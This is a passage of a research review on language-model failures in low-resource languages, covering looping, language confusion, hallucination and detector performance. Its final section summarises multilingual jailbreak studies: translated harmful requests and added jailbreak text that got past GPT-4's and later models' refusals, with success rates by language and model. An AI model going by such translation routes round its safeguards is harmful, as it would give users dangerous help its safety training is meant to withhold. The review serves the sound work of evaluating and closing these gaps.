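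Random sampling did not remove the model's uncertainty. When Ivgi and colleagues raised the temperature for a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, it repeated itself less but invented more, and it produced fewer correct facts. Users can easily spot a loop but may not notice an invented fact, so a setting that prevents loops can make the output less safe to rely on. Ivgi and colleagues left repetition penalties for later work.

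This account implies that a model will loop more in languages that are scarce in its training data, just as Pythia looped more early in training. If a ten-trillion-token training set had the same language shares as the crawl, it would contain roughly a billion tokens of Tagalog and 100 million of Quechua, less than Pythia had been trained on when its output was still mostly repetition. This comparison overstates the problem, because a modern model also draws on what it has learned from English, while Pythia had nothing else to draw on at that stage. Ivgi and colleagues ran their tests in English, so extending the account to other languages is an inference that needs its own evidence.

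### Loops in low-resource languages

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three leading models of mid-2025 write short texts at temperature zero in Aymara, spoken in the Andes, and Bemba, spoken in Zambia. They counted a text as degenerate if it contained at least ten repeated 4-grams. Of the texts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22.3% were degenerate, compared with 5.8% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and none from Claude Opus 4. Most of the team works at Google, whose model had the highest rate.

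In English, the three models used similarly varied vocabulary, and large differences appeared only in the low-resource languages. This supports the fallback account. But Claude's result shows that a model can avoid loops in a low-resource language, even at temperature zero. The companies do not publish enough about their training to explain the difference.

Two studies outside the low-resource setting suggest how often models loop in general. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), models wrote freely without the usual chat format, and 6.8% of the texts were degenerate. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compared 13 models on four topics and found that the vast majority of texts were fine, but Mistral models looped in about one in eight answers about health misinformation.

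| Texts | Model | Share that loop or degenerate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aymara and Bemba | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.3% | Xu and colleagues |
| Aymara and Bemba | GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | Xu and colleagues |
| Aymara and Bemba | Claude Opus 4 | 0% | Xu and colleagues |
| Free writing, no chat format | Qwen models | 10.3% | *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* |
| Free writing, no chat format | DeepSeek models | 1.9% | *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* |
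| Health misinformation | Mistral models | 12–14% | *Beyond "AI Language"* |

The studies define loops differently, so small differences between rows mean little. But the table shows that the choice of model can matter as much as the language.

Published loop rates for Māori, Yoruba and Quechua are hard to find. The closest figures for Quechua are those for Aymara, which is spoken in neighbouring areas and also has little digital text. For Yoruba, the closest is an average over 17 African languages from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning*. They had small Qwen3 models solve school mathematics problems while reasoning in the language of the question, and tracked the share of repeated 4-grams. One copy of the model saw only the African-language problem, while a second also saw the English translation and solution. Training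 moved the first copy's token probabilities towards the second's. In the smallest model, repetition fell, and the share of problems it solved in at least one of twelve attempts rose from 9.1% to 15.5%. Because the guidance came from the same model, part of the problem seems to be that the model has trouble using what it already knows when it works in a language it handles poorly.

*Multilingual in Name Only?* (Adeeba, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison of the same models doing the same task in two languages, Urdu and English. The team collected 93 Urdu stories from GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1, each written to a given title. They dropped a 70-billion-parameter Llama model because it fell into loops after about 500 words. The other three avoided such loops but kept returning to the title. For a set of translated English titles, they repeated the title phrase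 3.5 to 5.8 times as often in Urdu as in English. Titles from Urdu literature, which the models apparently did not know, produced about ten times as much of this repetition as well-known fables. Given the title of Ismat Chughtai's "The Quilt", a 1942 story about hidden desire, Qwen wrote about an actual quilt and used the word 35 times. This repetition looks like a milder form of looping, in which the model reuses words from the prompt because it has no plot to draw on.

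In a study by Oppong and colleagues, native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili read the output of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and noted repetition in all four. It was worst in AfriqueQwen's Twi, which also contained unrequested Bible verses, as one might expect from a corpus heavy in scripture. Oppong and colleagues did not count loops. AfriqueQwen also had no safety tuning, so differences in later training may explain part of the contrast with the other models.

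Some evidence also comes from Chinese, a much larger language. In *One Byte, One Token* (2026), engineers converted a 27-billion-parameter model to work on single bytes, and its reasoning repeated more in Chinese. They attribute this to the smaller amount of Chinese text in the conversion training, but they did not test this by varying the amount. They also found that some of the visible stutter came from the display software, which sent text twice when the three bytes of a Chinese character arrived one by one. The same answer was clean when the software delivered it all at once. Amharic characters also take three bytes, so someone who sees a stutter in Amharic should rule out the software before blaming the model.

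A link between scarce training text and repetition loops is therefore plausible and has some direct support, but no study here varied only the amount of text in a low-resource language while keeping the model and task the same.

### Output in another language

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test for output in the wrong language. It distinguishes between answering an Arabic question entirely in English, switching language for some lines, and inserting single foreign words. The benchmark covers 15 languages, and the Llama Instruct and Mistral models showed severe language confusion in many of them. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) later tested Llama3-8B and found that it mostly switched to English.

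The benchmark's line-level scores come from a fastText language identifier. Line accuracy is the share of lines in the right language, and the line-level pass rate is the share of answers with no lines in the wrong language. If each of ten answers has nine lines in the right language and one in English, accuracy is 90% and the pass rate is zero. For small languages, the identifier's errors affect both scores.

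Native speakers and script checks can catch problems that such scores miss. Adeeba and colleagues searched their Urdu stories for characters from other scripts and found them in 86 words. These made up about 0.06% of all words but were spread over 24 of the 93 stories, or about one in four. Most were in Latin script, but DeepSeek also inserted Chinese and Russian words. The words usually had the right meaning. For example, a Chinese word for "serious" appeared in place of the Urdu one.

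The errors also cluster within stories. DeepSeek wrote 61 of the 86 words, an average of two per story. If each had occurred independently, about 27 of its 31 stories would have contained at least one, but only 15 did. One of Qwen's stories repeated the same half-Latin, half-Urdu word ten times. Such clustering would be expected if an error in the context makes another more likely, as in a loop, but it may instead be that some topics lead to more foreign words.

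Characters in DeepSeek's Urdu stories also switched to Punjabi partway through. In Pakistan, people write both languages in the same script, so a script check cannot detect the switch. Oppong and colleagues' readers saw switches between less similar languages. Qwen 2.5 switched to French, Wolof or Yoruba when answering in Twi, and to Chinese or Japanese when answering in Amharic.

Repetitive text can also score well on a measure that only checks which language the output is in. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), researchers changed the internal activations of two small models to make them answer in Chinese instead of English. Strong interventions often produced loops, even where the share of Chinese text was high. Anyone trying to fix output in the wrong language therefore also has to check for repetition.

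### Supplying the words from a dictionary

If a model lacks the words of a language, a user can put them in the prompt. In October 2026, Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues tried this in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* with six Southeast Asian languages, from Indonesian to Hitu, a small language of Indonesia's Maluku Islands. They used three inexpensive commercial models: Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

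The plain prompt named a language and a topic. The second included examples by a native speaker. The third had three such examples and 300 dictionary entries with meanings and, where available, sample sentences. Thirty entries were for common words and 270 were for rarer words related to one topic. Few of these languages have reliable word-frequency data, so the team estimated how common each word was from its English equivalent. The models wrote 54,000 texts in total.

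The off-target rate in this study is the share of words that do not appear in the language's dictionary. Two native speakers per language also rated a sample of the texts for fluency from 1 to 5, without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

| Language | Dictionary entries | Off-target rate, plain prompt | With examples | With examples and word list | Paragraph fluency, plain prompt | Paragraph fluency, with word list |
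|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 71,017 | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 4.76 | 4.81 |
| Vietnamese | 33,968 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 4.72 | 3.54 |
| Javanese | 65,568 | 0.252 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 4.39 | 3.81 |
| Minangkabau | 33,149 | 0.370 | 0.221 | 0.064 | 3.42 | 3.92 |
| Acehnese | 10,638 | 0.413 | 0.315 | 0.064 | 2.63 | 3.44 |
| Hitu | 1,347 | 0.836 | 0.609 | 0.060 | 1.61 | 2.83 |

The measure exaggerates the fall in Hitu from 0.836 to 0.060. The words in the prompt come from the same dictionary that decides which words count as Hitu, so a model that strings those words together will score well even if the sentence makes no sense. A real Hitu word that is missing from the small dictionary counts as an error. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes replied in English that it did not know Hitu well enough, and these honest replies received nearly the worst possible score.

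The dictionary-based off-target rate did not match speakers' judgments of Javanese text. With the plain prompt, a quarter of the words were not in the dictionary, yet speakers rated the paragraphs 4.39 out of 5. The dictionary mainly covers the Yogyakarta variety, while an annotator spoke another dialect. When the prompt supplied words from that dictionary, the off-target rate improved but fluency got worse. Fluency also fell in Vietnamese, where annotators pointed to dictionary words that were valid but uncommon in everyday speech.

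The fluency ratings are therefore the better evidence, and they support a smaller claim. Word lists improved fluency in Minangkabau, Acehnese and Hitu, the languages in which the models were weakest, but mostly reduced it in languages the models could already write well. Even with word lists, Hitu paragraphs averaged 2.83, just below the level that the guidelines describe as clear in meaning but with some errors.

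Letting the models reason before answering made less difference than the word list. Across the three languages where the list helped, reasoning lowered Gemini's off-target rate from 0.294 to 0.233 and GPT's from 0.347 to 0.322, while Claude's rose slightly. The team also tried replacing the human raters with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It rated the Hitu texts 1.19 points too high on average, and its ranking of them correlated only weakly with the speakers' (0.15).

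## Hallucination in low-resource languages

In translation, a hallucination is output unrelated to the source sentence. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) tested whether a small error in the source would affect ChatGPT's translation. They added a stray "or" to the start of an English sentence about a state where people speak Italian at work and use Latin in religious ceremonies. ChatGPT's Croatian translation meant "They are mysterious figures who hide behind the Spartacist Alliance."

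In question answering, a hallucination is a false statement about the world. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the capital of Irion County, Texas. It correctly answered Mertzon in English and German, but answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali.

Researchers can check a translation or a summary for hallucinations by comparing it with the text the model received, but they need an outside reference to check a fact. A true statement can still count as a hallucination in a summary if the source text does not contain it.

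Some studies use the term "hallucination" more loosely. Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, include replies that are merely irrelevant. When a speaker asked in Hindi how old someone's children were, GPT-3.5 deflected by saying it would be happy to help answer the question, but it made no false claim. The paper also classes Mandarin as a low-resource language, so its results are hard to compare with those of other studies.

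### Translations that lose their source

Guerreiro and colleagues mainly studied M2M-100, a family of open translation models from 2020 that covers 100 languages. They translated 2,009 Wikipedia sentences in each of 64 directions, half into English and half out of it. These sentences had no added errors.

Two methods were used to detect hallucinations. The first measured how much each translation depended on the source sentence, as opposed to the words the model had already written. It flagged translations with an extremely low contribution from the source, then removed from the flagged set any that other tools rated as close in meaning to the original. The second counted repeated four-word sequences to catch loops.

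| Model | Parameters | Low-resource pairs, mean rate | Low-resource pairs, median rate | Medium-resource pairs, mean rate | High-resource pairs, mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, small | 418 million | 15.2% | 2.9% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 1.4% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M, large | 12 billion | 11.2% | 2.2% | 0.034% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.4% | 0.6% | 0.055% | 0.005% |

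The medians are far below the means because a few language pairs had very high rates. Hallucinations were also more common in translations out of English than into English, with rates of 6.2% and 1.8% for the small model. In a separate test without English, the medium model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations from Romanian to Armenian and from Afrikaans to Zulu, two pairs for which it had little or no training data.

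Some of the invented text came from the training data. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language, and different models produced the same toxic text for unrelated source sentences. Guerreiro and colleagues found exact matches for this text in the web-crawled translation pairs used to build the training set, so a wrongly paired sentence can reappear as the translation of an unrelated one. Hallucinations were no more frequent in medical text than in Wikipedia text.

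Making the model larger reduced hallucination less in low-resource pairs than in others. SMaLL100, a small model trained to imitate the largest M2M model, hallucinated much less, though its translations were not necessarily better overall. It was trained on the same number of sentence pairs for every direction, so languages with more data did not dominate. Its smaller decoder, the part that writes the translation, may have made it rely more on the source.

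Switching to a second system after a hallucination also helped if the second system came from a different family. Other M2M models often failed on the same sentences, presumably because they were trained on the same data. ChatGPT and NLLB, a later translation model from Meta, improved the translations considerably and almost eliminated loops. ChatGPT made different errors. For example, it once replied in Vietnamese that it could not translate a sentence into Vietnamese because the sentence was in English. A second attempt at such sentences usually produced a proper translation.

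Those models are now several generations old. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and five language models on sentences about COVID-19 in 36 languages. When the test set appeared in 2020, more than half of its languages had no commercial translation system. All 36 now have at least one, but the quality varies. Bengali, Hausa and Nepali all had a usable system for translating into English. Dinka, Kanuri, Nigerian Fulfulde, Kinyarwanda and Eritrean Tigrinya had no fully usable system in either direction. Among the African languages in the test, only Arabic, Swahili and Lingala had usable systems in both directions.

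A translation is "usable" here if it overlaps enough with a human one on two automatic measures. The team checked the thresholds with people for only a few languages. On one of the measures, BLEU, a score of 30 out of 100 counts as understandable and anything below 10 as almost useless. Some systems scored below 5 when translating into languages such as Dinka. Bansal and colleagues attribute such scores from language models to hallucination, although a very clumsy translation could also score this low.

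### False answers in 30 languages

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) estimates how often 11 open models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters give false information. GPT-4 wrote about 51,000 questions based on Wikipedia articles in 30 languages. The models answered them, and a detector compared each answer with the article and flagged the tokens it classified as hallucinated.

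The detector misses some hallucinations and flags some correct text, so the team adjusted its counts:

hallucination rate = (precision × flagged tokens) / (recall × all tokens)

Precision and recall mean the same as for language identifiers, but here they apply to hallucinated tokens. If the detector has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 and flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, about 900 of the flagged tokens are hallucinated. Since these are 60% of all hallucinated tokens, the text contains about 1,500 hallucinated tokens, or 15% of the 10,000.

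Hallucination rates ranged from 5.8% in Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, to 16.8% in Hebrew. Across the 30 languages, the team found no correlation between a language's hallucination rate and its share of Common Crawl or number of Wikipedia articles. Models wrote longer answers in languages they handled well, and those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total but not a higher proportion of them. Smaller models hallucinated more overall, and so did models that officially support more languages.

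Hebrew's position depends heavily on the adjustment. The detector's recall was 33% in Hebrew and 69% in Sindhi, while its precision was about the same. These figures imply that it flagged roughly 6.7% of the Hebrew tokens and 4.9% of the Sindhi ones. The adjustment turns this modest difference into a nearly threefold one. This may be correct, but the team measured recall in both languages on errors that GPT-4 had inserted, and real errors may be easier or harder to detect.

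The study also leaves out Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil, where one would expect the most hallucination, because even the best commercial models of the time wrote them too badly to produce test data. The questions came from each language's own Wikipedia, so the Sindhi questions may have been easier than the Hebrew ones.

### Rates per answer and per token

*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) found a link between hallucination and a language's resource level. Its benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, tests whether a model's answers are consistent with a passage it has been given. Five models answered 1,000 questions per language about Wikipedia passages in English, German, Danish and Icelandic. A small classifier, trained on correct answers and on false ones written by GPT-5-mini, then marked the hallucinated tokens.

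| | Qwen3-0.6B, per token | Qwen3-0.6B, per answer | Qwen3-14B, per token | Qwen3-14B, per answer | Cogito 70B, per token | Cogito 70B, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 7% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| German | 9% | 17% | 3% | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Danish | 17% | 52% | 8% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Icelandic | 36% | 60% | 17% | 26% | 15% | 19% |

The hallucination rate per answer is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated token. It peaked at 60% for Icelandic answers from Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The four models with 12 billion parameters or more had rates of 18% to 27% in Icelandic. Beyond that size, more parameters did not always lower the rate.

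These figures are not reliable estimates for Quechua, because Icelandic has nearly 40 times as many pages in the web crawl and the rates for a language with less text could be considerably higher. Thoresen and Smart also warn that their classifier may raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages, which would exaggerate the gap.

The two kinds of rate can rank languages differently. Suppose a model gives 100 answers in each of two languages.

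| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 200 | 50 |
| Tokens in 100 answers | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Answers with a hallucination | 50 | 20 |
| Hallucinated tokens in each of those answers | 20 | 25 |
| Rate per answer | 50% | 20% |
| Rate per token | 1,000 / 20,000 = 5% | 500 / 5,000 = 10% |

One language can have a larger share of answers with hallucinations while another has a larger share of hallucinated tokens. A long answer has more chances to contain an error, and errors concentrated in a few answers leave the rest without any. In the benchmark, Qwen3-0.6B in Danish and Qwen3-14B in Icelandic both hallucinated 17% of their tokens, but 52% of the Danish answers contained an error, compared with 26% of the Icelandic ones.

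The hallucination rate per answer is more informative for someone who relies on a single answer. The rate per token is better for comparing languages because it adjusts for length, but it depends on the tokenizer. If the tokenizer splits an unfamiliar name into six pieces in Icelandic and two in English, the same wrong name counts three times as much in Icelandic.

The evidence conflicts even after this adjustment for length. All five models in Thoresen and Smart's test had their lowest rate per token in English, followed by German, Danish and Icelandic. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found no such pattern across a much wider set of languages. The earlier *Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) checked generated biographies in 19 languages against Wikipedia and found differences between high- and low-resource languages. The different tasks may explain part of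 the disagreement, since reading a passage in Icelandic mainly tests how well a model understands Icelandic, whereas answering from memory also depends on which facts it has learned.

### The same questions in five languages

A more controlled approach is to ask the same questions in different languages. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, 100 questions about population and health statistics. They asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba.

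| Language of the question | Correct about Nigeria | Correct about the UK | Correct about the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 49% | 50% |
| Yoruba | 11% | 28% | 27% |

For all three countries, the models did worse when asked about the same facts in Yoruba. One question was about the age range of the women interviewed in a 2024 Nigerian health survey. All eight models answered it correctly in English, seven in Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yoruba.

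The larger problem for Nigerian users is that the models often lack the facts in any language. Even in English, the best model answered only 29% of the questions about Nigeria correctly. Statistics are especially hard, however. In a wider set of English questions about all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 got 96% right on culture and 98% on politics, but 26% on statistics. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that models learn these figures poorly because they appear in tables inside PDF reports instead of in prose.

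Switching to Yoruba lowered some models' scores much more than others'. On the Nigerian questions, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 28% to 24%, while Mistral Large 3's fell from 17% to 2%. Letting the models answer Yoruba questions in English raised the average score by only 1.9 points, so difficulty in writing Yoruba was not the main cause of the drop.

These error rates count blank answers and refusals as wrong, so they don't measure hallucination alone. The Nigerian facts also have limited variety, because 81 of the 100 answers come from a single survey report.

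### Whether detectors get worse too

If a model hallucinates more in a language, an automatic detector could warn the user, as long as the detector still works in that language. Datta and colleagues tested detection in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, using four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions covered school and university subjects, as well as simple facts such as capitals and official languages.

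Their best detectors were small classifiers applied to a model's internal activations as it begins to answer. Others checked whether the model gave consistent answers when asked the same question several times. The team scored each detector by its AUROC, which is the probability, as a percentage, that it rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100.

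On questions about capitals, the models' accuracy was 64% lower in Bengali than in English and 66% lower in Urdu, while the scores of one activation-based detector were only 6% and 11% lower. The contrast was weaker on academic questions. In the humanities, accuracy in Bengali was 36% lower and the detector's score was 22% lower. The detector's scores probably fell less than the models' accuracy because a detector only has to choose between two labels, while a model has to choose the right tokens from many thousands.

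This stability depends on training the detector on the language it will be used for. When Datta and colleagues trained a detector on English alone, it averaged about 56 in Bengali and 52 in Urdu on questions about capitals, barely better than chance. Training it on all five languages together raised the scores to 71 and 67. For a language such as Quechua, someone would first have to collect questions with known answers, and the study tested no language that small.

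A detector that catches the same share of false answers in every language still misses more of them in languages where the model gives more false answers. The models named the right capital in about 77% of cases in English and 26% in Urdu. If a detector caught 70% of the false answers in both languages, it would miss about 7 per 100 questions in English and 22 in Urdu. The measured gap in accuracy may be somewhat too large, because scoring relied on finding the exact reference spelling, which was less reliable outside English.

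### What a reader can check

Without a reliable detector, readers have to catch the errors themselves. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues asked annotators in five large languages to mark hallucinations and rate how likely each one was to fool a reader. The annotators rated about 40% as likely or very likely to do so. Unlike most people reading a chatbot's answer, they had a Wikipedia article for comparison.

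In many languages, such an article may not exist. The team wanted about 1,000 Wikipedia articles per language that were reasonably long and had no warning label, such as a notice about missing references. They found 984 in German, 519 in Sindhi and only 186 in Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. They note that long articles can be scarce in smaller languages and that warning labels are much more common outside English.

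A reader who knows only Sindhi has fewer places to look up a suspicious date or name than a reader of German. Someone who also reads English or Urdu can check sources in those languages, if they cover the subject. More errors probably go unnoticed as a result, but Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did not test how often readers in smaller languages catch them.

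## Refusal rates when harmful requests are translated

Models learn to refuse mostly from English examples, so researchers test other languages by translating harmful requests and counting how often a model answers them. In 2023, the models behind ChatGPT gave harmful answers far more often in low-resource languages. In a 2026 test, the gap had almost disappeared for several leading models in languages such as Bengali and Swahili. Some open models still have a large gap, and the evidence on smaller languages conflicts.

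### GPT-4 in twelve languages

The most quoted figure comes from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). Yong, Menghini and Bach machine-translated 520 harmful English instructions into 12 languages, gave them to GPT-4 at temperature zero and translated the answers back into English. They counted an answer as harmful if it encouraged the harmful aim or offered at least one useful step towards it. Refusals included answers in which GPT-4 said it did not understand the language. They classed the remaining answers as unclear because they were nonsense, misread the request or commented on which language it was in.

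| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiZulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Arabic | 3.7% | 93.9% | 2.5% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |

The paper's headline figure, 79%, is higher than any rate in the table. It is the share of instructions that received a harmful answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages: isiZulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. If success in each language were independent of the others, the share would be:

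1 − (1 − 0.531)(1 − 0.431)(1 − 0.289)(1 − 0.160) = 0.84

The observed figure is slightly lower because the same instructions tended to succeed in several languages. A combined rate is useful for assessing deliberate misuse, since an attacker can try one language after another, but it does not measure how often a single request in isiZulu or Guarani succeeds.

It is fairer to compare the 79% with rates counted the same way for other groups of languages. People often compare it with a rate of under 15% for larger languages, as the literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) still does, but the 15% is an upper limit for each language separately.

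| Group of four languages | Average rate in one language | Rate in at least one of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | 35.2% | 79.0% |
| Medium-resource | 8.3% | 21.9% |
| High-resource | 3.4% | 11.0% |

The gap is still large, about tenfold within a single language and sevenfold across four. It appeared in almost every topic the team examined.

Some of the harmful answers were more useful to an attacker than others. Yong and colleagues found that an English jailbreak produced more detailed answers than translation did. They could not tell whether the many unclear answers in Hmong and Guarani came from bad translations or from GPT-4's weakness in those languages. Some of these answers were repetition loops, and in others GPT-4 mistook a request for a computer script for one about a play.

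### MultiJail and its two scenarios

In the same month, a team at Alibaba's DAMO Academy and two universities published the MultiJail test in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Native speakers translated 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample of the translations. The low-resource languages were Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

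The accidental scenario covers people who write in their own language, such as someone in distress who asks about self-harm in Swahili. They are not trying to get around the safeguards, but the model may answer anyway. The deliberate scenario adds a known English jailbreak text to each translated prompt. A program translated the answers into English, and GPT-4 then labelled them. In a smaller trial, its labels agreed closely with human evaluators' labels (κ = 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

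| Accidental scenario | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | At least one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.6% | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% | 27.3% |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both gave harmful answers about three times as often in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. Of the rates Deng and colleagues highlighted, Bengali's were the highest, at 28.3% for ChatGPT and 12.7% for GPT-4.

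In the deliberate scenario, the average over the nine languages was 80.9% for ChatGPT and 40.7% for GPT-4, compared with 72.1% and 28.3% in English. A language's resource level made little difference here. The team suggests that the jailbreak text largely determined the outcome.

In this scenario, GPT-4 also gave a harmful answer to 79% of prompts in at least one language. This matches the Brown University figure only by coincidence, because that team's prompts contained no jailbreak text.

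The two papers' results are more alike than their headlines. Both used the same version of GPT-4, and their Bengali rates were almost identical, at 13.3% and 12.7%, although the prompts and translators differed. The Brown team found much higher rates mainly because it tested isiZulu, Scots Gaelic and Hmong.

The choice of prompts also affects the unsafe rate. In a pilot study, Deng and colleagues used 30 languages and 15 prompts that OpenAI had published as examples designed to get past GPT-4's safeguards. ChatGPT's unsafe rate in low-resource languages was about 55% on these prompts, compared with 14.9% on the full set of 315 prompts in three languages.

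### Newer models on the same prompts

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated MultiJail with 13 newer models. Across 81,900 answers, the average unsafe rate was 24.5% in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones.

| Model | Low-resource rate minus high-resource rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5-7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
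| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

Llama 3.1, EXAONE and Mistral Large 3 account for the whole average gap. The other ten models have an average gap of −0.2 points, so they were about as safe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as in the larger languages. Llama 3.1 and EXAONE are small open models with about 8 billion parameters each. Mistral Large 3 is also open but has 675 billion, so a large model can have a gap too.

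Some details of the analysis are inconsistent. Lee and colleagues write that all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had gaps within one percentage point, but they report a gap of 2.8 points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They date all 13 models to 2025 and 2026, although Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 came out in 2024. They also mark Mistral's gap as statistically significant but not the larger gaps of Llama 3.1 and EXAONE.

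Lee and colleagues report p = 0.24 for the average gap, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. But if each language has the same number of answers, the two groups contain about 24,600 and 32,800 answers, and the same test would give a p-value far below 0.001. The reported value fits a sample of roughly 2,000 answers. So although the average gap is small, the p-value is not good evidence that it arose by chance.

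Although the gap was small, more than a fifth of the answers were unsafe even in high-resource languages, compared with about 4% in the accidental scenario of 2023. The total of 81,900 answers is exactly two per model for each prompt in each language, which would fit a test of both MultiJail scenarios. GPT-4's average unsafe rate over both scenarios in 2023 was about 23%, close to the new figures. If half of the new answers came from prompts with a jailbreak text, the gap for plain requests may be larger than the combined gap, because resource level mattered little in the deliberate scenario.

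Lee and colleagues report separate results for plain requests in their main experiment, but only in English and Korean. They reduced 1,235 harmful prompts to one or two plain sentences each. On average, five closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English. Five open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4, complied 6.0 points more often in Korean. Korean has far more text than Yoruba or Quechua, so the result is weak evidence about low-resource languages. But it suggests that open models are more likely than closed ones to refuse less often when requests are translated.

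### Smaller tests of translated requests

Marx and Dunaiski, of Stellenbosch University, tested Swahili, Afrikaans, isiZulu and isiXhosa. The last two have much less text than Swahili. They machine-translated the MultiJail prompts, translated them back into English and kept only 47 whose meaning survived especially well. They gave these prompts to seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and labelled the answers by hand.

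Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the single prompts in any language. Its rates were 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili, or about eight and six answers. Across all models, language clearly affected how many answers were irrelevant or nonsensical, but its effect on harmful answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

With only 47 prompts, the test can miss low rates of harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers 5% of the time would give none in about one test out of eleven. Every model also had its lowest rate in English, so the results are compatible with a small remaining gap.

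The fall since 2023 is much smaller for Swahili than Marx and Dunaiski suggest. They compare their results with a Swahili rate of 83.49% in the original MultiJail study, but that figure cannot be for plain requests. On those, ChatGPT averaged 14.9% over Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and its Bengali rate alone was 28.3%, so its Swahili rate was at most 16.5%. The 83.49% probably comes from the deliberate scenario.

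The later results for isiZulu are more encouraging. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of the Brown University prompts in 2023, while GPT-4o gave them to fewer than 10% of the prompts in the later test. The two tests used different prompts, but that probably does not explain the whole drop. In longer conversations, all the models gave harmful answers much more often, in English as well as in the African languages.

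Two other tests confirm that some open models still have a safety gap between English and other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English. With the same prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, the model gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375, or 9.3%. The rate was similar in all five languages, from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. A small safety model labelled the answers, so individual rates are uncertain, but the direction of the gap agrees with Lee and colleagues' result for the same model.

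*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) covers newer open models. Translation made harmful answers 2.4 to 4.4 times as frequent as in English for Google's Gemma, the American research model Olmo and two versions of the Swiss model Apertus. The paper also warns that a model's English results do not predict how safe it will be in other languages.

### Seventy-eight low-resource languages

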